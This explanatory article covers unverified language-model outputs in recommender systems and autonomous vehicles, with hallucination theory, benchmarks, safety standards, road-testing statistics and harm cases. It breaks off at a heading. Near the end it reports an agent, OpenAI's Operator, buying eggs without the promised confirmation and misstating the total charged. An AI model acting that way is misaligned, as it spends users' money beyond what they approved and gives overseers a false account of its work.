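# Reliability of autonomous systems built on language models: unverified outputs in recommender systems and autonomous transport

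## How a language model's output becomes a recommendation or a driving action

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Companies now build these models into systems that choose things for people or control machines, such as shopping assistants that pick a product, travel apps that plan a holiday, and cars that respond to spoken requests or, in some designs, steer along a path the model has produced. Such a system is autonomous to the extent that it acts on the model's output without a person's approval. Its reliability depends partly on how often the output is wrong and partly on what happens to a wrong output before it takes effect.

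Recommendation and road transport differ greatly in how a model's output takes effect. A recommender is a system that selects or describes items, such as products, films, recipes or places, for a particular user. It mostly produces text, which the user can ignore. A vehicle may turn a model's output into movement within a fraction of a second, with nobody reading it, so an error can directly become a hazard. The underlying models work in much the same way in both fields, and the way they generate text explains many of their errors.

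### Generating text one token at a time

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the phrase, computes new probabilities ("the" is now the most likely, at 0.77) and picks again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

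Because the model chooses each token by a random draw, the same question can get different answers. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so a wrong word early in a reply affects what follows. For example, if a reply names a hotel that does not exist, the model may well go on to describe the hotel's pool.

The model answers questions by the same procedure. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the most likely next word is "Charles", and then "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. The probabilities describe which words tend to follow which. The model doesn't look anything up at any step, and the most probable continuation can still be false.

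Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out when language models can be expected to hallucinate. Their main example is a person's birthday. A model trained to predict text learns that a date follows "was born on", so it will complete the sentence with a correctly formatted date. If that person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no pattern from which to infer it, but a model that has had only this training will still tend to supply a date.

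Their theorem ties generation to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors drawn at random, and sort it by the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. Let m be the share of the pile that this procedure puts on the wrong side. Then the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

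2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies, which ordinary training tends to keep small. One person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the sorting goes no better than a coin toss, m is one half and the bound comes close to 1: nearly every date the model produces will be wrong.

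In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on country capitals, which appear many times. This holds even when the training text contains no errors, but it applies to models that have only been trained to predict text. Later training can teach a model to reply that it does not know.

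That later training encourages models to guess, because developers choose between models by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, by abstaining, made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. The right penalty depends on the use, since, as they point out, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm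 than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

### How often current models guess

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. For systems that act on a model's output, it is more useful to define the term slightly more broadly, as output that asserts something unsupported by the input, the data or the world. Examples include a scene description with a pedestrian who is not in the camera image, and a recommendation for a hotel that is not in the booking database. Output can also be bad without being a hallucination. For example, an accurate recipe for peanut noodles is dangerous to a user with a peanut allergy.

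The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures models' tendency to answer when abstaining would have been better. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models get no search tool or reference text and are told to answer only if confident. A separate grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect replies divided by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and not attempted replies.

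In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate varies more than tenfold among leading models. It also varies with settings, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but is 4% at medium effort on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

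A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A model with a high rate may still know a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort answers 58% correctly and has a net score of 54, so it gets only about 4% wrong. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about 21 more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Which model is the better component depends on what the surrounding system does with a wrong answer.

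These figures show that several of the strongest models available still answer about half the time or more when they have no correct answer to give, even when explicitly told to abstain if unsure. The figures do not predict how often a shopping assistant or a car will err, because the benchmark deliberately asks for things that only an expert would know, while a deployed system usually supplies the model with catalogue records or sensor data. Comparisons with the 2025 results are also unsafe, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones in October.

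### Shown, stored or executed

A model's output can take effect in three ways. A system may show it to a person, who decides what to do. It may store the output as data, in a user's profile or a training set, where other software will later treat it as a fact. Or a machine may execute it, by placing an order or following a path. These often overlap, for example when stored output affects what a system shows later.

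Output is unverified if the system shows, stores or executes it before an independent check, which is a mechanism that accepts or rejects an output without relying on the model that produced it. For example, a system can independently check a hotel's name by looking it up in the booking database, but not by asking the model whether it is sure.

Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. They discarded the answer if the model found a disagreement. This reduced errors for all four models they tried, though it also discarded some correct answers. The filter is useful, but it misses errors that the model repeats, such as the same wrong date in both answers.

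When an output fails a check, the system needs a simpler fallback behaviour, such as stopping, asking the user or showing a plain list of search results, because otherwise the check can only report the problem.

A person who reads the output can also catch errors, but not reliably. Someone who asks for a hotel in an unfamiliar town does so because they don't know the hotels there, so they can't judge the answer.

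### Inside a recommender

Older recommenders use records of clicks, ratings and purchases to predict which items a user will want, and rank the items in a fixed catalogue. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide newer designs by whether the language model assists such a system or replaces its core.

As an assistant, the model converts item descriptions into numerical representations that the ranking software can use, which helps with new items that nobody has bought yet. It infers a user's tastes from past behaviour and reviews and writes them into a profile. It can also invent training data, such as plausible purchases for users who have made few. Much of this output is stored and never shown to customers.

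A language model at the core of a recommender system generates the recommendation itself, either as text or as a code that identifies an item. It can also explain its choice and discuss it with the user. Some recent systems use the model as an agent that stores information about the user, calls search tools and revises its choices over several steps. Wang and colleagues list Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, ByteDance's HLLM and Kuaishou's OneRec among the deployed systems that use language models in various roles.

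A recommender that ranks a catalogue may suggest something unsuitable, but the item will exist, whereas a model that writes freely can recommend items that do not. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that is not in the database.

A common design tries to prevent this by searching before writing. Suppose a traveller asks for a beach with family activities, then adds that it should be near a historic town. Search software finds, say, ten resorts in a database, and the system adds their records to the model's input along with the request. The model writes a paragraph recommending two of them, with reasons, and the app displays it. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that errors cascade through such a pipeline. For example, if all ten resorts are far from any historic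 town, the model has no good option to recommend and may word its answer in a way that hides the mismatch.

Checks can be added at several points along this path. After the search, ordinary code can confirm that each record meets the hard requirements, such as dates and price. After the model writes the recommendation, code can match every resort name to a database entry, which would catch PalmSky. To catch an invented children's club at a real resort, the code would also have to compare each facility in the text with the fields of the record. The record may have no field for checking a claim that the beach is quiet. If the system is an agent with permission to book, it also needs a check before the payment, because paying turns the suggestion into an action.

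Meanwhile, the model may have written "prefers family beach holidays" into the traveller's profile, when the traveller might have been asking for a sister. The system doesn't show that line to anyone, but uses it as the starting point for the next search.

### Inside a vehicle

The most widespread use of language models in cars is the voice assistant. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the manufacturers that have introduced or are developing one. Earlier voice assistants filled in fixed templates, so their makers could read every sentence in advance, which is not possible when a language model composes the answer freely. If a driver travelling at speed asks whether it is all right to overtake on the right when the left lane is blocked, the model may approve a manoeuvre that is legal in another country but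 illegal in the one where they are driving.

Kumar and colleagues wrote unsafe requests of this sort, one for each of 129 driving risks, and gave them to six models. Refusal rates on technical risks ranged from 19%, for two of the models, to 58%. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current assistants may do better. A spoken answer follows the shown route, but once the assistant can also set a destination or pass a request to the driving software, the car executes the same sentence.

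Driving models, or vision-language-action models, operate closer to the controls. They take camera images and text and produce a planned path, which is the sequence of positions and headings the vehicle is to follow over the next few seconds. Some, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo, also write out a reason for the path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the general design as a = H(F(x)). The input x combines images, often from six to eight cameras, with an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", the car's speed and steering angle, and sometimes measurements from a laser scanner. F is a language model extended to images, which merges these inputs into an internal representation. H turns that representation into an action, a.

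In some models, H is the text generator. The model emits tokens that stand for positions or commands one at a time, as it would emit ordinary text, and a small program converts them into numbers. Other designs compute the coordinates directly, refine a path step by step from random noise, or score a set of candidate paths and choose the best.

When a car driven by a language model approaches a cyclist, its cameras record the scene and the model produces a series of points that lead around the cyclist and back into the lane. A controller converts the points into steering and acceleration, and the cycle repeats with new images. The natural place for a check is just before the points reach the controller. Software that does not use the model can compare the path with obstacles detected by a laser scanner or radar, with the edge of the road and with the grip of the tyres. If the path fails the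 check, the software can switch to a fallback such as braking to a stop. Some models skip the points and issue steering, throttle and brake values directly. These values are much harder to check, because the steering angle at one instant does not show where the car will be in three seconds.

Hu and colleagues contrast these single systems with dual systems, in which the language model only advises. It describes the scene or proposes a manoeuvre, and a separate planner calculates the path and can enforce physical and safety limits before the car moves. The planner can check the model's output independently only to the extent that it has its own information about the road. If the model's description omits a cyclist and the planner has no other source, the planner may calculate a smooth, feasible path through the cyclist's position.

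## Why output errors are treated as a safety problem

The argument for treating a language model's errors as a safety problem has five steps:

1. A model's output is sometimes wrong, and its fluency does not reveal the error.
2. Some systems act on the output before anything has checked it.
3. Some of those actions can injure people or cost them money.
4. Even a low error rate produces many errors in a system that runs often enough.
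5. Designers should therefore assume that some outputs will be wrong, and build the surrounding system to cope with them.

This is compatible with models being very good. Its force depends on the system, though, and each step has exceptions.

### From a wrong output to a harm

Fluent wording can hide bad decisions as well as factual errors. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024), a survey of language models in robots and vehicles, describes decisions that sound reasonable but are poor. In one experiment it covers, researchers showed road scenes to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model recognised dangerous situations and sensibly advised driving more cautiously, but had difficulty telling the state of a traffic light. Someone reading its advice would have no reason to suspect that it had misread the light. Newer models probably read traffic lights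 better, and some often decline to answer when they would be wrong, but none does so every time.

Systems differ widely in whether they check a model's output before acting on it. In DiLu, a research design that the survey describes, a language model reads a description of the traffic and writes out its reasoning, and a decoder turns the result into a command such as "accelerate" or "turn right". The decoder doesn't check the decision, but the commands control only a simulated car. Another research design, Agent-Driver, tests the model's path for collisions with nearby objects and, if it finds one, sends the path back to the model for revision. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate safety layer in its driverless taxis checks every path the driving software proposes. The second step of the argument therefore applies to many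 shopping and travel assistants, which show their text directly to the customer, but much less to robotaxis.

Most bad recommendations are trivial. Someone who follows a poor film recommendation loses an evening. But suppose an assistant makes ten million recommendations a day, 1% of them are wrong, and one in a thousand of the wrong ones could hurt somebody, perhaps by suggesting a dish that contains an allergen. Then 100 of the 100,000 daily errors are dangerous, and they would barely affect an overall satisfaction score. It therefore makes sense to check film recommendations lightly and focus on allergens, medical advice and payments.

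### Hazards with no broken part

Safety engineering for car electronics has traditionally focused on faults. The main standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, for instance because a chip fails or a programmer has made a mistake. A language model that approves an illegal manoeuvre has not malfunctioned in this sense, because the hardware and the program both worked as their developers intended.

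The car industry has a second standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). It defines a *functional insufficiency* as either an incomplete specification or a limit on the technology's performance. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot process, or a sensor's range may be too short. An insufficiency can stay dormant for years until a specific feature of a situation, called a *triggering condition*, activates it.

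ISO's example is an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy in classifying objects. When the insufficiency lies in one component, ISO calls the result an *output insufficiency*. This may make the whole vehicle behave hazardously, here by braking needlessly. Harm follows only in some circumstances, such as when a lorry is close behind and its driver cannot stop.

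Language-model errors fit this scheme well. When a voice assistant wrongly approves overtaking on the right, the insufficiency is that the model doesn't reliably apply the rules of the country the car is in, and crossing a border could be the triggering condition. The approval is an output insufficiency, and becomes hazardous behaviour if the car carries it out. ISO also distinguishes a *single-point* insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a *multiple-point* one, which does so only together with insufficiencies in other components. Adding an independent check turns a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one, because the check must also fail before hazardous behaviour results.

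ISO lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms as within the scope of ISO 21448, and has since published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 is still an imperfect fit for language models. Engineers applying it try to identify triggering conditions and test the system's response to them, but people can phrase a request to a language model in too many ways to test, and the quality of the answer may vary even when the request is the same. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for conventional software. The standard also applies only to road vehicles, so developers of a shopping assistant can adopt its approach but are not bound by its requirements.

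*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard on other grounds. Treating functional insufficiencies separately from faults requires two sets of safety activities that must be kept consistent. More seriously, for cars that drive without constant supervision, ISO suggests breaking down an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how. It gives engineers no method for working out how many bad paths per million a driving model may produce.

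### Action hallucination

A driving model can produce faulty movements as well as false sentences. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an action hallucination as an action that would violate physical or environmental constraints if carried out, such as a path through a solid obstacle or a movement beyond a joint's limits. They write mainly about robots, but many driving models generate paths in the same way.

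Soh and Lim argue that part of the problem comes from the design of the model and would remain with more training data. Many models produce an action by passing a random point, z, through a continuous function, so nearby points give similar actions. For example, a robot may be able to pass a kitchen island on the left or the right, with some values of z producing a left route and others a right route. If z moves gradually from a value that gives a left route to one that gives a right route, the route must also change gradually, and somewhere in between it runs into the island. The model will occasionally draw one of these in-between values.

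They also derive a lower limit on how often this happens. In the simplest case, with two equally likely routes and the same smoothness limit everywhere, it reduces to

H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1

where H is the probability of a hallucinated action, 2W is the width of the gap between the two groups of safe actions, L is the fastest rate at which the action can change as z changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If W/L is 0.01, at least 0.8% of actions fall in the gap. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the model would have to switch from left to right within about 2.5 millionths of a standard deviation of the random input. A smoother model, which engineers usually prefer because it is more stable, does worse.

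The model can avoid this problem by always going left, which gives up variety that a robot may not need. Or it can first choose between left and right and then compute a path for that side only. Models that write positions as tokens already make discrete choices, so this result does not apply to them. But as Soh and Lim point out, the outcome then depends on the component that makes the choice, which can choose badly.

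The result also assumes that no chain of safe actions connects the two options, but on the road one often does. A car with room to brake could shorten its planned path until it ends before the obstacle, shift it sideways, and lengthen it again on the other side, and every path in between would be safe. A driving model may still hallucinate in this case, but the geometry doesn't make it unavoidable. Once the car is going too fast to stop, swerving left and swerving right become separate options and the argument applies in full. A path down the middle is also most dangerous then.

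Precision and long tasks pose two further difficulties. When only a very narrow range of actions will work, as in pushing a peg into a hole, a model that spreads its outputs smoothly will mostly miss. Refining the action over several steps helps. Precision matters less in an ordinary traffic lane, which leaves some room for error. In a long task, small chances of failure accumulate. A robot that has at most a 99.9% chance of making progress at each of 1,000 steps has at most a 37% chance of completing them all. The practical remedy is to check and replan along the way. These difficulties arise even when the model has perfect information about its surroundings, and errors in perception add to them.

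### How often a rare error happens

Driving models plan continually, so even a tiny error rate leads to many bad plans. If a model made ten plans a second and one in a million was bad, each car would make 36,000 plans an hour and produce a bad one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 1.08 billion plans a day, about 1,080 of them bad.

Such a fleet would have far fewer than 1,080 crashes a day. A plan covers several seconds, but the car follows only the first tenth of a second before a new plan replaces it. Even if a bad plan calls for a hard swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car moves only 1.5 centimetres sideways in that time, and the next plan can correct it. An independent check may also reject the plan before the car follows it. The road may be empty, or other drivers may get out of the way.

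This reassurance depends on the next plan being good. If errors were independent, the chance that any particular run of 20 plans was entirely bad would be negligible, at one in 10 to the power of 120. But consecutive plans are based on nearly identical camera images. If low sun or an odd road marking has misled the model once, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Suppose the average is still one bad plan per million, but the bad plans come in runs of 20. The fleet then has 54 two-second runs of bad plans a day instead of 1,080 isolated errors. The same swerve, kept up for two seconds, would carry a car six metres sideways, well out of its lane. An average error rate is therefore a poor measure of danger without some measure of how errors cluster.

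Rapid improvement in models helps. A thousandfold improvement would reduce the example fleet's bad plans from 1,080 a day to about one. However, a successful fleet also grows, which raises the number of bad plans, and any structural errors of the kind Soh and Lim describe would need a change of design. Rarer errors are also harder to find and measure, which makes it harder to confirm that the models have improved.

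### What road testing can show

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a fatality in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that a car is no worse than the human rate, n has to be large enough that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

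n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, this gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That distance assumes no deaths during the test. A single fatality raises it to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to record 96 deaths. Injuries are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to test the injury rate. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about ordinary crashes from road testing, but very little about the rarest and most severe ones.

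The distances now look possible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which a fleet covers 275 million miles in under 16 months. But Waymo accumulated these miles mostly by running its service, and a company deciding whether to launch one doesn't have them yet. Waymo's published comparison also groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't directly answer Kalra and Paddock's question.

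The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the test. But developers keep updating the software, and miles driven by last year's version are evidence about this year's only if the updates did no harm. Results from one place may not hold in another. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so their record is little evidence of how they would drive on a mountain road in snow.

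In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who reworked the problem with colleagues defends the calculation. The researcher agrees that the assumption that everything stays the same is normally wrong, but argues that it is still useful to ask whether a claim would hold under these ideal conditions, because many would not. The researcher also disputes Kalra and Paddock's starting point, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. The better question, on this view, is how much the miles add to the confidence already gained from design reviews, simulation and other tests. This seems right, and Waymo works in a similar way. Before it releases a software version, it argues that the version is safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and it later uses the crash record to test that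 process.

An independent insurance-industry study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is a strong argument for allowing such cars on the road but a weak one for trusting a model's output without checks, because the crash rate is for a complete system that includes a separate safety layer. Human errors are also more scattered. Some drivers will misread a confusing junction, but every car in a fleet running the same software may misread it in the same way.

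### The cost of checking

Checks can also cause problems, and too many of them can make a system useless. Suppose a check in the example fleet wrongly rejects one good plan in 100,000. Each car then has a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, and false alarms outnumber bad plans by ten to one. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, the check would cause the needless highway braking in ISO's example. With a gentler fallback, the car keeps following the previous accepted plan for a tenth of a second while the model produces another. It brakes only if several plans in a row fail, so an isolated false alarm has almost no effect.

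Asking for another plan also adds risk. Soh and Lim analyse a system that proposes plans until a checker accepts one or it reaches q attempts. If the checker accepts a bad plan with probability ε, the chance of ending up with a bad plan can be as high as q × ε. If the checker misses one bad plan in a thousand, 20 attempts raise this upper limit to 2%. Allowing more attempts reduces unnecessary stops but gives the checker more opportunities to accept a bad plan, so a designer has to set limits for both unnecessary stops and accepted bad plans.

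Even a fairly modest check can greatly reduce the number of bad plans that go uncaught. If a check missed one in every thousand bad plans, the example fleet would have about one uncaught bad plan a day, as few as if the model itself made bad plans a thousand times less often. This holds only if the check's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, which is unlikely if both rely on the same cameras.

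Declining to act is not always safe either. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of language models controlling cars, lists refusals, long delays and the wrong kind of manoeuvre among the failures that can create a hazard. If a driver asks the car to slow down, for example, refusing or delaying could be dangerous. Checking outputs is easier in recommender systems, because looking up a hotel in a database takes a moment and a false alarm only means the customer sees one fewer suggestion. The harder problem for these systems is deciding which errors are serious enough to check for.

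## Recipes, diets and destinations: recommendations that led to harm

### A recipe for toxic gas

Some dangerous recommendations are easy to check for. In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, a web page that generated recipes from shoppers' lists of leftovers. The tool added a few pantry staples to the listed food, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). DailyAI identified the model as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

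By August people were entering non-food items. Given bleach and ammonia, the Meal-bot produced a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", described as the perfect non-alcoholic drink, and suggested serving it chilled. Most news reports said the mixture would give off chlorine gas, but Newshub (2023) named chloramine, the main gas that bleach and ammonia produce. Both gases damage the lungs. Other suggestions included a "bleach-infused rice surprise" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine*.

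No report mentions anyone making the drink. The people who typed in bleach mostly wanted to see what the Meal-bot would do, and they shared the results as jokes. Their screenshots don't show how often it gave dangerous advice to people who entered only food.

Pak'nSave blamed "a small minority" for using its AI recipe generator inappropriately. According to TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy*, the company promised to keep adjusting its controls, pointed to the instruction in its terms that users rely on their own judgement, and added a warning notice. Next Nature reported that the tool stayed online with some changes to what users could do. The company retired it in March 2025, after it had received 144,000 visits and generated about 88,300 recipes.

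The company was right that nobody was meant to enter bleach, but a text box that accepts any word makes such entries likely. The system did not check each ingredient against a list of foods, which a supermarket already has. Ordinary code could have done this before the model wrote anything, and it would have blocked the recipes in these reports. It would not have caught bad instructions for real food, such as undercooking kidney beans. The warning notice was a much weaker measure because it left the recipe on the screen and relied on the reader to spot the danger.

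### Sodium bromide in place of salt

A second case involved a serious injury, but the evidence about the model's part in it is weaker. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Blood tests seemed to show too much chloride, because bromide can register as chloride in the usual laboratory method. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

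As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He could find advice only on eating less sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

According to the doctors, who never saw the conversation, the man had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They think the answer probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning, and they inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

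Their test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that the patient received the same one. The bromide poisoning is well established, but the claim that he consulted ChatGPT rests on his own account, and nobody has shown that it told him to eat bromide. Some news coverage ignored this distinction, including a Jerusalem Post article that stated as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that the focus on AI had overshadowed the more relevant medical story.

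If the answer was about cleaning, it may have been accurate and would have passed a fact-check, but it would still have been unsuitable for someone planning a diet. Asking what the user wanted the answer for would have helped. Software outside the model might also have helped by searching each answer for the names of poisons and adding a warning not to eat them. It would often warn chemistry students needlessly, but they would only have to read an extra line of text.

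OpenAI's response was similar to Pak'nSave's. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for treating any health condition and users should not rely on the output as a sole source. OpenAI also said that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional advice. Both versions of ChatGPT the man might have used are now old, and a current model would be more likely to warn him.

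### Hot springs, canyons and mountains

In July 2025 Tasmania Tours, an Australian travel company, posted an AI-generated article on its website about the best hot springs in Tasmania. The article listed Weldborough Hot Springs, which it described as a "tranquil haven" in the forests of the north-east. Weldborough is a real village, but it has no hot springs. The owner of the local hotel told Ralphs (2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*) that she was soon getting about five calls a day, with at least two or three people turning up to look for the springs. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to find them.

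The company had outsourced its marketing to a firm that used AI. Its owner normally reviewed each post, but this one went online by mistake while he was abroad. Publishing software that required his approval would have held it back, but he might not have noticed the error because the company is based in New South Wales. "Our AI has messed up completely," he said, and the company deleted the article. The harm to travellers was a wasted journey. The company said that online abuse and the damage to its reputation had been "soul-destroying".

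Readers had little reason to be suspicious, because the article appeared on a tour operator's site and also listed a real thermal spring in southern Tasmania. Advice to double-check what a chatbot says does little to help people who don't know they are reading AI-generated text.

Saueurs also recounts two cases that the BBC reported in 2025. In Peru, two tourists paid about €140 to reach a remote road in the Andes in search of the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. The account comes from a local guide, who overheard them and stopped them from going on. In Japan, two travellers used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike and got the wrong operating hours for the ropeway down, which left them stuck on the mountain in the dark. Looking up place names would have caught the canyon and the hot springs, but the ropeway is real, so catching that error would have required checking its timetable.

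Mountain rescues are harder to attribute to AI advice. On August 31, 2026, rangers reached three novice hikers stranded on Mount Shasta in California, one with an injured knee. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and packing list. The sheriff's office said Gemini's recommendations for food and water were far below what they needed. But the hikers had also planned for an eight-hour ascent and reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time to turn back. They then lost the route in the dark. A Forest Service manager told Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, that the hikers had at least tried to do some research, but "kind of turned their brains off".

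Hikers in other rescues had also used chatbots alongside other sources. A helicopter crew in British Columbia lifted a 16-year-old off a ledge after he had planned his hike with Anthropic's Claude but also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. In *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*, Landymore describes two hikers near Vancouver who had used ChatGPT and Google Maps and walked into spring snow in flat-soled sneakers.

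Peterson found no increase in rescues as more people used chatbots. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. The Mount Shasta office handles about a dozen rescues a year and expects 2026 to be average. Wyoming had 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. If calls continued at the same pace, the 2026 total would be about 385, close to the 2024 figure. Rescues should have risen if chatbots were causing many accidents, so a large effect is unlikely. A small effect could easily go unnoticed in these figures, which also don't measure how many accidents good chatbot advice has prevented.

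Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, told Ralphs that studies suggest 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. That may well be true, but it does not mean that most of the itineraries are dangerous, since a wrong opening time for a café counts as a mistake.

### Eggs that nobody ordered

In all these cases a person read the advice and chose to follow it, but an agent with access to a payment card can act without waiting for a person to decide. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses its own web browser, for a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and logged it in to grocery sites where he had saved his card details.

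Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart, another grocery service, while Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43. It incorrectly reported the total as $19.68.

OpenAI had said in its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. After the egg purchase, OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This wording suggests that the model itself determined when to ask for approval. If so, the confirmation was not an independent check, because the same misjudgement that led Operator to buy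 the eggs could also lead it not to ask.

OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. A stronger design would keep the card details out of the agent's reach and release them only when the user approves a specific shop and amount. Fowler's card app worked independently of Operator but could notify him only after the purchase. The loss was small, and most shoppers could probably have cancelled or returned a more valuable order. A mistaken email or non-refundable flight booking by an agent would be harder to undo.

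### Who is responsible for checking

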